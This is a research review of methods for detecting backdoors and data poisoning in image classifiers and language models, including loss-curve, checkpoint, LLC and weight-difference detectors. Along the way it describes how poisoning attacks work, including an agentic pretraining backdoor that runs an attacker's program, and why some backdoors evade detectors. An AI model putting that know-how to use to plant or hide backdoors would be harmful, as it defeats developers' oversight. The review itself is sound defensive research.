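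ABL beat the two older static methods by a wide margin, but the comparison was unfair. The reported rates imply that ABL flagged about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in each test, and most tests had that many poisoned images. Spectral signatures usually flagged about 1,400, so even a perfect ranking would have found less than a third of the poisoned images. On one attack, which blends a faint picture into the image, 98% of the images that spectral signatures flagged were poisoned, compared with 82% for ABL.

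Activation clustering flagged nothing in many of the tests, probably because about half of the target class was poisoned. When Yuan and colleagues divided the poison among five target classes, activation clustering found 87% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.2%, while ABL found only 13%. Which method looks better therefore depends heavily on how the attacker distributes the poison.

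ABL also did worse on average than SCAn and AGPD. SCAn's advantage may not extend to light poisoning, because at a poisoning rate of 0.5% it found almost none of the poison, while AGPD still found about 90%. These results come from AGPD's own developers, but they are enough to show that beating activation clustering and spectral signatures is no longer a demanding test. Newer static methods also target poison that blends into its class. For example, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each example with a reconstruction based on clean reference samples.

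ABL and SCAn miss different attacks. On CTRL, which leaves the labels correct, ABL found 90% of the poison and SCAn found none. On Adap-Blend, which is designed to make poisoned and clean activations look alike, SCAn found 99% of the CIFAR-10 poison and ABL found almost none. Adding a loss history to SCAn might therefore catch more poison, even though the loss history is the weaker method on average. It would help AGPD much less, because AGPD already found nearly all the CTRL poison and 89% of the Adap-Blend poison.

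### BaDLoss: examples learned unusually fast or slowly

ABL can fail when poison is harder to learn than clean data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) found that how hard the poison is to learn depends partly on the poisoning rate. With one trigger, a faint pattern of random noise, the network learned poisoned images more slowly than clean ones when few images were poisoned, and faster when many were.

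Their method, BaDLoss, looks for curves that are unusual in either direction:

1. Include 250 images known to be clean in the training data.
2. Train a network for 30 epochs and measure every image's loss after each one, leaving out epochs in which the average loss suddenly rises.
3. Compare each image's loss curve with the 50 most similar clean curves.
4. Discard the 40% of images whose curves are furthest from the clean ones, then train a new network on the rest.

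If s is an image's list of losses and g₁ to g₅₀ are the nearest clean lists, the anomaly score increases with the average distance:

(‖s − g₁‖ + … + ‖s − g₅₀‖) / 50

Suppose a typical clean image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs. A poisoned image that the network learns quickly might have losses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and one that it learns slowly might have 2.3, 2.2 and 1.9. Their Euclidean distances from the clean curve are about 1.73 and 1.67, so BaDLoss would flag both, while a search for low losses would find only the first.

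Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on datasets that contained several attacks at once, each with its own target class. Seven attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 in total, and six poisoned about 10% of GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. After retraining, the average ASR was 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on GTSRB. The paper reports averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for the other defences, but these include the undefended network. Without it, the averages are about 61.7% and 83.5%.

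The next table shows the average ASR for several of the defences, with all the attacks at once and with one attack at a time.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, all attacks | GTSRB, all attacks | CIFAR-10, one attack | GTSRB, one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 89% | 79% | 74% |
| Neural Cleanse | 81% | 89% | 56% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 83% | 89% | 66% | 60% |
| Spectral signatures | 46% | 81% | 22% | 51% |
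| ABL (modified) | 64% | 86% | 81% | 45% |
| BaDLoss | 8% | 10% | 4% | 33% |

BaDLoss was clearly the best of these methods against simultaneous attacks. Against one attack at a time, BaDLoss did best on CIFAR-10, but Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers from the finished network, did much better than BaDLoss on GTSRB.

These results do not isolate the value of the loss history, because BaDLoss discarded 40% of the data and spectral signatures only 15%. Discarding more data removes more poisoned images even if the method ranks images no better. Suppose 8% of the images are poisoned, and a detector's scores for clean and poisoned images follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, with the poisoned average one standard deviation higher. Discarding the top-scoring 15% of images would remove about 44% of the poisoned ones, and discarding the top 40% would remove about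 75%, so the same detector would leave more than twice as many poisoned images in the data when it discarded only 15%.

The larger cut can't explain the whole result, because removing 40% of the images at random would leave the share of poison unchanged. So the loss curves must contain useful information, but the experiment doesn't show whether they contain more than the activations. BaDLoss also had 250 clean images to compare with, while spectral signatures and activation clustering use none. Alex and colleagues found ABL's unlearning stage unstable in their tests, so they replaced it with removing 15% of the data and retraining. A fairer test would give every method the same clean images and compare how well each ranks the training examples, or at least have each method discard the same number.

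Discarding so much data also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the tests with one attack at a time, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 85% with BaDLoss and 92% without a defence. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may discard too many images from rare classes, whose loss curves can be unstable. An attacker could also choose a trigger and poisoning rate that make the loss curves of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones.

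### Telltale: patterns after convergence

Telltale doesn't require clean reference images or a fixed share of data to discard. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* after finding that neither low nor high losses reliably indicate poison. Poisoned images had lower losses than clean ones throughout training with an ordinary patch trigger, but always had higher losses with Narcissus, a clean-label attack that works with only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. When a trigger worked on only one source class, the loss curves of clean and poisoned images overlapped.

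Telltale has five steps:

1. **Train normally** and record every example's loss in each epoch.
2. **Keep only the losses after convergence**, when the loss on separate validation data has levelled off. In a typical run of 120 epochs, this meant roughly the last 30.
3. **Compress each list of losses** with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
4. **Apply a Fourier transform**, which re-expresses the compressed list as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
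5. **Cluster the results** with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without knowing in advance how many there are.

For a compressed list x₀, x₁, …, x_(T−1), the Fourier transform computes

X_k = Σ x_t · e^(−2πikt/T)

for each frequency k, where the sum runs over t. Each X_k has an amplitude, which is the size of the wave, and a phase, which is its position. Telltale uses both.

The transform adds no information, since inverting it recovers the original list. It also preserves the relative distances between lists if one compares the complex numbers X_k directly. Its benefit must therefore come from treating amplitude and phase as separate measurements, which changes which examples are close together. Telltale transforms the compressed list instead of the losses themselves, so the frequencies don't correspond in any simple way to how the loss rises and falls between epochs.

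According to the paper's abstract, Telltale found at least 95.52% of the poisoned examples with an FPR of at most 0.61%. Most of the results in the body of the paper are within these bounds, and the few exceptions are still strong. Telltale found 94.65% of the poison in a set of spoken digits, and its FPR was 1.24% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 1.97% against an adaptive attack.

Gao and colleagues compare Telltale with two methods that train a network to expose poisoned examples. Confusion training (CT) mixes the suspect data with clean examples that have random labels. The random labels stop the network from learning the clean part of the suspect data, so the examples it still fits are probably poisoned. ASSET alternates between lowering the loss on known clean data and raising it on all the suspect data. These effects roughly cancel for clean examples, while poisoned ones end up with a high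 loss. Unlike Telltale, both methods need clean data.

| CIFAR-10 test | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91%, FPR 1.5% | 12%, FPR 8.3% | 96%, FPR 0.6% |
| Trigger for one source class | 73%, FPR 37.5% | 97%, FPR 2.4% | 98%, FPR 0.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 65%, FPR 24.6% | 93%, FPR 4.9% | 95%, FPR 2.0% |
| No poison | FPR 37.0% | FPR 6.6% | FPR 1.2% |

Telltale did best in every test, although CT was close on two of the attacks. But Gao and colleagues did not run activation clustering or spectral signatures. They relied on earlier papers in which ASSET and CT had beaten those two methods. This indirect comparison is risky because ASSET's results vary so much between studies. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ASSET found only 20% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 examples on average, with a false positive rate of 35%, though they suspect their choice of network affected the result.

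The adaptive attack provides the best evidence that loss curves can identify poisoned examples that activation-based methods miss. It is a version of Adap-Blend, which Gao and colleagues note had evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCAn. But SCAn found nearly all of the Adap-Blend poison when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, whereas the Telltale test poisoned 0.3%. Running the static methods on the same lightly poisoned data would show how much Telltale adds.

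### Which parts of Telltale matter?

When Gao and colleagues used the whole loss curve instead of only the part after convergence, detection of a patch trigger fell from 99.9% to 90.2% and the FPR rose from 0.17% to 2.13%. Detection of Narcissus fell by a similar amount, from 96% to 84%.

The other steps had a larger effect on false positives. Without the compression, the FPR rose to 35%, and without the Fourier transform it rose to 40%. Without either, Telltale found 69% of the poison at an FPR of 47%, which is not much better than guessing. Some of this drop may come from DBSCAN, which uses a fixed radius to decide which points are neighbours. A radius that suits the transformed data may be wrong for the original losses, so a fair comparison would need a separate radius for each version.

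A backdoor can begin to work long before the network converges, as the early drop in loss in Li and colleagues' experiments suggests. Telltale discards the losses from this period because later losses are better for identifying poisoned examples, so it cannot identify when the backdoor began to work.

Telltale may not need the original training history. A developer with the finished network and the training data could continue training for another 30 epochs and record the losses then. If those losses worked equally well, Telltale's success would show that late losses are useful, but not that the developer had to save them during the original run. Replacing Telltale's curves with each example's average loss over the same epochs would test whether the order of the losses matters.

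### How many of the flagged examples are poisoned?

In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the attacker used a patch trigger to poison 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 of the 50,000 images. Telltale found 99.9% of them, which is practically all 500. Its FPR of 0.17% applied to the other 49,500 images, giving about 84 false alarms. The precision was therefore

500 / (500 + 84) ≈ 86%

For Narcissus, with 25 poisoned images, the same calculation gives 24 correct detections and about 305 false alarms, for a precision of 7%. That precision is good enough for cleaning the data but a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the images.

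The number of flagged images also doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale's FPR of 1.24% corresponds to 620 images, more than the 584 it flagged in the patch-trigger test. Activation clustering had a similar average FPR in Tamang's runs, 1.3%. Telltale is therefore much more convincing as a way to clean data a developer already suspects than as a test for backdoors.

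Many of Telltale's false alarms seem to be images that are unusual for other reasons. In two of the attacks, the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. The poisoned images that Telltale missed were often ineffective, since the network did not give the attacker's label to about 60% of them.

### SEEP: combining losses with activations

A developer who has both kinds of evidence can combine them. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the training history to find a few examples that are very likely to be poisoned, then searches the final activations for others like them. The paper fine-tunes BERT, a small language model, for three epochs on data that is usually 20% poisoned.

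SEEP first scores each example by how confident the model was in its label during training. If p is the probability the model gave to the label after an epoch, the score is the average over epochs of

1 / (1 − p)

SEEP uses the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds. It adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's last hidden layer, then the neighbours of those, and so on until the new examples no longer resemble the seeds.

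He et al. compared SEEP with its first step alone, discarding the same number of examples in both cases. They tested on SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI (question-answering examples). The table shows the ASR after retraining.

| Dataset and trigger | Training history alone | SEEP |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| SST-2, replaced words | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 5.2% | 4.8% |
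| QNLI, replaced words | 48.8% | 15.6% |

The history was nearly enough by itself when the trigger was a fixed sentence, but not when the attacker replaced words with synonyms. Even an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label on 22% of the triggered inputs for SST-2 and 13% for QNLI, so SEEP came close to the best possible result on the synonym attacks.

Activations alone also did worse than the combination. When He and colleagues made activation clustering discard as many examples as SEEP, it missed 53% of the poisoned examples on SST-2 and 52% on QNLI, averaged over four attacks, while SEEP missed 2.4% and 0.5%. But DAN, a stronger static method that compares final activations with those of clean validation data, missed only 3.1% on QNLI. On a set of news articles, DAN missed 0.5% and SEEP 0.3%, so the training history added little there.

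SEEP's score may also depend less on history than it seems to. Suppose the model's confidence in an example is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 after the three epochs. The terms in the average are 2, 10 and 1,000, so nearly all of the score comes from the last epoch. An example the model learned earlier, with confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, would score much lower. Choosing the seeds by the finished model's confidence might therefore work almost as well, and would make SEEP a static method. He et al. show that the combination works better than its parts do alone, but crediting the improvement to the earlier epochs would require a comparison with this static version.

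### What if the model sees each example only once?

BaDLoss and Telltale need repeated loss measurements for every example. These are easy to collect for an image classifier that trains on the same 50,000 images in every epoch, although BaDLoss measures the losses again after each epoch instead of reusing those from training. Large language models are often trained on most of their pretraining text only once, so an ordinary training log has at most one loss for each document, computed before the model learned from it. Neither method can build a loss curve from a single value.

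A developer could create the loss curves after training by running saved checkpoints on the training data. Computing a loss takes roughly a third as much computation as a training step, so measuring every document at 30 checkpoints would take about ten times as much as the original training. Testing a random 1% of the documents would take much less computation, but if the attacker had planted only 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the sample would contain two or three of them on average. Telltale's clustering step needs at least four similar examples to form a group, so the sample would probably contain too few.

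## Can checkpoint statistics reveal that a hidden behaviour is being learned?

A developer who cannot follow the loss of every document can still compute one number for the whole model at each checkpoint and look for sudden changes. Researchers have used such numbers to find stages in the training of small language models, but nobody appears to have tested one for detecting backdoored models. A lightly planted backdoor would probably also have little effect on these numbers.

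### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training, whereas most research on how networks work analyses the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of six research orientations in interpretability. The main proposal of developmental interpretability is that important structures often form in distinct periods, so a researcher can find them by looking for times when the network changes unusually.

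Checkpoint statistics are attractive for backdoor detection because the defender doesn't know the trigger, and so can't test for the hidden behaviour at every checkpoint as they could for a known skill such as arithmetic. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe their approach as "unsupervised", meaning that it can detect a change before anyone knows what has changed.

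### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues track the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The LLC is low when a network's weights can change in many ways without raising its loss, which makes the network in a sense simpler than its number of weights suggests.

The definition starts from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change lowers it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and in the simplest case it follows the rule

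V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Lau and colleagues give two examples with only two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it stays at zero along both axes, and λ is only ¼. Halving ε halves the first region but shrinks the second by only about 16%.

Measuring this volume directly is impractical for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling:

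1. Start from the checkpoint's weights and compute the loss on n examples.
2. Take a small step that combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise.
3. Repeat this many times and record the loss along the way.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The estimate is therefore

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

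where β is 1/ln n. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,690. If the loss is 3.000 at the checkpoint and averages 3.010 nearby, the estimate is about 87. Each sample takes roughly as much computation as one training step, so the cost depends mainly on the number of samples and checkpoints.

The theory requires a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They cannot guarantee that the estimated values are accurate for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but they are more confident in how the estimates rank a network's parts.

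### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and estimated its LLC throughout training. They smoothed the curve and treated its plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, as boundaries between stages. This gave five stages, and they looked for changes in the model that coincided with each.

| Training steps | What changed |
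|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of an induction circuit formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, for example, the model can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". The LLC fell while the first part of this circuit formed, so a detector that flagged only rises would have missed that stage.

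A second experiment is more suggestive for backdoors. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to solve regression problems from examples in its input. In two late stages, the LLC fell and the model became worse at problems with unusually large inputs but kept improving on typical ones. The change in the LLC therefore coincided with a change in behaviour that typical inputs would not reveal. But many weights in the final layers also fell to zero during these stages, a much larger change than a backdoor requires.

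Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training with other random seeds. But they looked for changes in behaviour only after drawing the boundaries between stages, and anyone who measures enough things will probably find one that changes in any given period. They also expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, to produce separate stages in the curve.

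Both of these models were clean. If normal training has several stages, a new stage is not suspicious in itself. A detector would have to recognise a stage that a clean run would not have, which requires clean runs for comparison.

Those runs would also need similar training settings. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each weight update into the next) all lowered the LLC. Khilar found a related problem with the detector that compares a model's final weights with those of its base model. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold for a backdoor. Rescaling the weight changes to a normal size removed both false positives, and the detector caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. An LLC detector might need a similar correction.

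### Why a backdoor may not show up

Any statistic based on average loss gives rare examples little weight. Suppose that 0.1% of the training examples are poisoned and that the model's loss on them falls by 5 nats as it learns the backdoor. A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is a natural logarithm, and a fall of 5 nats makes the attacker's output about 150 times more likely. The mean loss over all the data falls by only

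0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats

If learning a hidden behaviour lowers the mean loss by only 0.005 nats, the drop would be difficult to notice. If the losses of individual documents have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the mean over 10,000 random documents has a standard error of 0.005 nats, as large as the drop itself. Using the same documents at every checkpoint reduces this noise, but the mean also falls as the model gets better at ordinary text.

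The problem is worse with clean test data, because they contain no triggered inputs. The model's progress on the backdoor therefore has no direct effect on the mean, no matter how many documents the developer tests.

The LLC is also an average over data, but dilution affects it differently. Suppose a backdoor depends on one direction in the space of weights, and that moving a distance x in this direction raises the loss on triggered inputs by ½hx² without affecting clean inputs. If a share p of the evaluation data is triggered, the formula for the estimate implies that this direction adds

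½ · nβph / (nβph + γ)

where γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. In theory, the direction counts fully, adding ½, for any p above zero, because the LLC describes what happens as the tolerance ε becomes arbitrarily small. The estimate works at a finite scale, though. With 100,000 examples, h of 1 and γ of 100, the direction adds 0.49 if all the data are triggered, 0.04 if 0.1% are, and nothing if the data are clean. A backdoor that uses many directions would have a larger effect, but the last result would still be zero.

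Clean data might give some indication of a real backdoor, because the backdoor may slightly affect clean inputs, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* gives a reason to expect this effect to be small. If a backdoor relied on directions to which clean predictions are sensitive, it would reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that survives such testing should therefore lie mostly in directions that have little effect on clean predictions.

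Wang, Hoogland and colleagues show that the LLC can depend heavily on the data used to compute it. They computed it separately for each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. By the end of training, two heads that help to continue repeated patterns had nearly the same LLC on general text. On computer code, one had a much higher LLC than the other, and further tests suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code.

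The equivalent for a backdoor would be to compute the LLC on triggered inputs, but the defender has none. A more practical option is to compute it separately for each source of training data. If the poisoned 0.1% all came from one website that supplied 2% of the data, 5% of that website's documents would be poisoned. If the loss on those poisoned documents fell by 5 nats, the website's mean loss would fall by 0.25 nats, 50 times the fall in mean loss over the full dataset. This helps only if the attacker has not spread the poison across many sources.

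### When does a backdoor begin to work?

To judge whether a checkpoint statistic changes at the right time, researchers need to know when the backdoor began to work. Souly and colleagues measured this in two experiments.

The gibberish backdoor experiment used 72 models, trained from scratch and regularly tested with the trigger. Models of different sizes began to produce gibberish at similar points in training when they were given the same number of poisoned documents, especially when that number was 500. At any given point, the larger models had seen as many poisoned documents as the smaller ones but much more clean text. The onset of the behaviour, like the attack's final success, therefore seems to depend mainly on the number of poisoned documents.

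In the other experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a checkpoint from halfway through the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate was similar across these runs after the same number of poisoned examples, so a near-constant number was again sufficient.

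The number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work was not exactly constant. It rose when a larger share of each poisoned batch was poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of separate weight updates, since packing the same examples into fewer batches gives fewer updates. The backdoor also weakened slowly when they continued training on clean data. An onset curve can therefore rise and later fall, and a detector that examines only the last checkpoint may be looking for a weaker backdoor than existed earlier.

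These results mean that dilution is a greater problem for larger models. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, about 22 times their share for the largest. If the loss on those documents falls by 5 nats in both models, that lowers the mean loss by about 0.0002 nats in the smallest and 0.000008 nats in the largest, although the attack is about as effective in both.

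A backdoor can also start working long after the model has seen the poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the general text used in pretraining, the first phase of training, and none of the data used afterwards. The backdoor made the model download and run an attacker's program when it saw a trigger, such as a file path containing the word "anthropic".

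Hu and colleagues tested the models after each training phase and counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The success rate was low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format of user instructions. The most successful version of the attack on the largest model had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A less common trigger, a string of unusual punctuation marks, had a success rate of only 10.5% at the end of training.

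The models began to show the behaviour during fine-tuning on clean data. Models pretrained without poison never produced the malicious command, so the cause must have been the earlier poison. A detector that correctly flagged the change during fine-tuning could still lead the developer to inspect the clean fine-tuning data instead of the poisoned pretraining data. Hu and colleagues measured the attack only once per phase, so their results do not show when during pretraining the models learned to connect the trigger with the command.

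All of these measurements require knowing the trigger, so they can't serve as detectors, but they can show whether a detector's alarm comes before or after the onset. A developer without the trigger would see something more like Hu and colleagues' tests on clean inputs. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. At the end of training, poisoned models that had learned the backdoor from ordinary-looking documents chose the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

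### Tracking information during training

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between the input images and the last hidden layer of image classifiers throughout training. This measure indicates how much detail about an image the layer retains. According to information-bottleneck theory, a network first takes in more information about its inputs and later discards what it does not need for the task.

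In one experiment, Liu and colleagues put a patch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class and gave all the patched images the same label. The information rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, but it stayed higher for the attacker's target class than for the clean classes. The poisoned images accounted for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network retained information about both the patch and the original image.

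This study uses several points in training, but it does not test a detector. Liu and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to separate them from the clean ones, and they propose a measure of how stealthy an attack is. A defender who doesn't know which images were poisoned could still compute one curve per class and look for a class that differs from the others. The patch experiment is a favourable case because about half of the target class was poisoned. Clean classes may also differ from one another, so the idea would need testing on clean datasets.

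It is also unclear whether such a detector would need the training history. The target class still had the higher value late in training, so measuring the finished network might be enough. However, the network would have to be trained with random noise added to its internal signals, as Liu and colleagues did to make the estimates meaningful.

### Sampling around the finished model

The functional-attribution method, which did almost perfectly in the test with hostile replies to software engineers, uses the same kind of sampling as the LLC but only on the final weights. It looks for inputs that the model handles in an abnormal way:

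1. Collect a small set of trusted examples.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of the final weights.
3. For each version, compute the loss on the trusted examples and on the input under inspection, using the model's original answer as the correct one.
4. Measure how closely the losses rise and fall together, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

Small weight changes that make a classifier less certain about one ordinary photograph of a plane should also make it less certain about others. If the classifier labels an image "plane" only because of a trigger, its loss on that image should respond to different weight changes. In tests on seven attacks and four image datasets, the method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor.

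The method examines the triggered input itself, so it avoids the limitation of clean data, which doesn't contain the trigger. A developer with the training data might already have such inputs among the poisoned examples and could try to find them by scoring the whole dataset this way, which would be a static method.

### Has anyone tested a model-level detector?

A literature search found no test of whether the LLC, or any other statistic tracked across checkpoints, can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The search was not exhaustive, so an obscure or very recent test may exist.

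The closest result comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. Their method, TRACE, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It subtracts the base weights and finds the mixture of two reference changes that best matches the result. One reference is the average change in models trained to answer harmful requests, and the other comes from models trained to refuse them or to do harmless tasks. If a and b are the amounts of the harmful and harmless references in the mixture, the score is essentially

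a / (a + b)

TRACE worked very well on models trained to answer harmful requests openly, with an AUROC of 0.995 when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. It did much worse on a backdoor that made models give toxic replies after the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp". Its average AUROC across four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights was 0.232, so backdoored models usually looked less harmful than clean ones.

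Bao and colleagues then added a third reference, built from 24 models per base model with the same kind of backdoor. This raised the average AUROC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.563 for one base model to 0.990 for another. The improvement also required examples of the attack, which a defender may not have. With only eight backdoored reference models, the AUROC was still about 0.35.

The weights may still contain signs of the backdoor despite the low original score. AUROC was below 0.5 for all four base models, so reversing the score would have given an average of 0.768, better than adding the third reference. But a defender would have to know to reverse it before seeing the results, and the direction might differ for other attacks. The test was also small, with at most five clean models for each base model, and it included models with 1% poisoning in which the backdoor barely worked.

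The only earlier checkpoint TRACE uses is the base model, so even a better result would not have shown that the path of training matters.

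## How much does one earlier checkpoint add?

Comparing a finished model with its base model is the smallest possible use of training history. The comparison starts from the weight difference:

ΔW = W_final − W_base

One earlier checkpoint can help a great deal. In the most direct test, a detector that had caught almost all triggered prompts caught only about half when the checkpoint was removed. It is much less clear whether the checkpoints in between would add more.

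### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Reese and colleagues found that trojans in TrojAI were significantly easier to detect when the source model was known. When networks are trained from different random starting points, subtracting one from another mostly reveals differences unrelated to a trojan. Weight analysis therefore suited the fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on those trained from scratch.

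A shared starting point did not guarantee success. Both object-detection rounds used public pre-trained models, but the linear weight classifier scored 0.96 in one and 0.52 in the other. TrojAI's rounds also differed in task and architecture, so we can't tell from them how much of the advantage came from the shared starting point.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to catch triggered prompts while a language model is running. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights, fine-tuning changes the output by ΔW · a. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple parts, ordered by size:

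ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along v by adding a vector along u to the output, with strength σ. Backdoor training may produce one of the largest parts because it repeats the same trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan show that, in an idealised case where every update comes from the same input v, the updates add up to a single part of this kind.

The detector works as follows:

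1. Compute ΔW for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the layer's results into the model's internal state.
2. Keep the 20 largest u directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 to 1.
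4. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The false positive rate should fall as the detector processes more conversations. After n − 1 harmless conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 45,000 conversations and, for a model with 32 layers, 1,160 directions, which gives a limit of about 5%, or about 10% with separate ranges for the user's and the model's text. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions respond to the same unusual prompts and the detector does not flag very small departures from the range.

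The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the detector had flagged by the end of the model's answer, and its false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
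| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the LoRA model with three triggers. They suggest that the detector did badly on that model because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the test with three rare triggers, the detector still flagged only 70%, so common triggers can't be the whole explanation.

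These figures measure detection of triggered prompts, not detection of backdoored models. A buyer who inspects a model before using it has the list of directions but no triggered prompt to show which one matters.

### Removing the base model

For the five models with reinforcement-learning backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan also ran the detector without the base model, taking singular vectors from the final weights instead of from ΔW. The table shows the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began to answer.

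| Model | With the base model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 99.7% | 50.9% |
| FPR on ordinary conversations | 0.5–0.8% | about 10% |

The version without the base model did much worse even though it had a far higher false positive rate. On two of the models, it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. On two others, the share flagged was the same with or without the base model, so the final weights alone are sometimes enough to detect the backdoor. Five models with one kind of attack are too few to say how often that happens.

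The earlier checkpoint did not have to be close to the attack. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the original Llama 2, so ΔW included all the safety training as well as the backdoor. How a detector uses the base model matters more. A simpler detector flagged prompts that the two models processed very differently. It caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at an FPR of about 2%, but it also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had changed how the model processed those too.

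### Finding the backdoor or only the fine-tuning?

A weight difference contains everything the model learned during fine-tuning, so a detector may find a real change that isn't a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested for this with control models, each trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

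Their methods translate directions in ΔW into ranked lists of words, which an auditor can read without running a triggered prompt. The best one estimates how the later layers would transform each direction before it reaches the output. It placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-weight model. The auditor would still have to recognise the word as suspicious.

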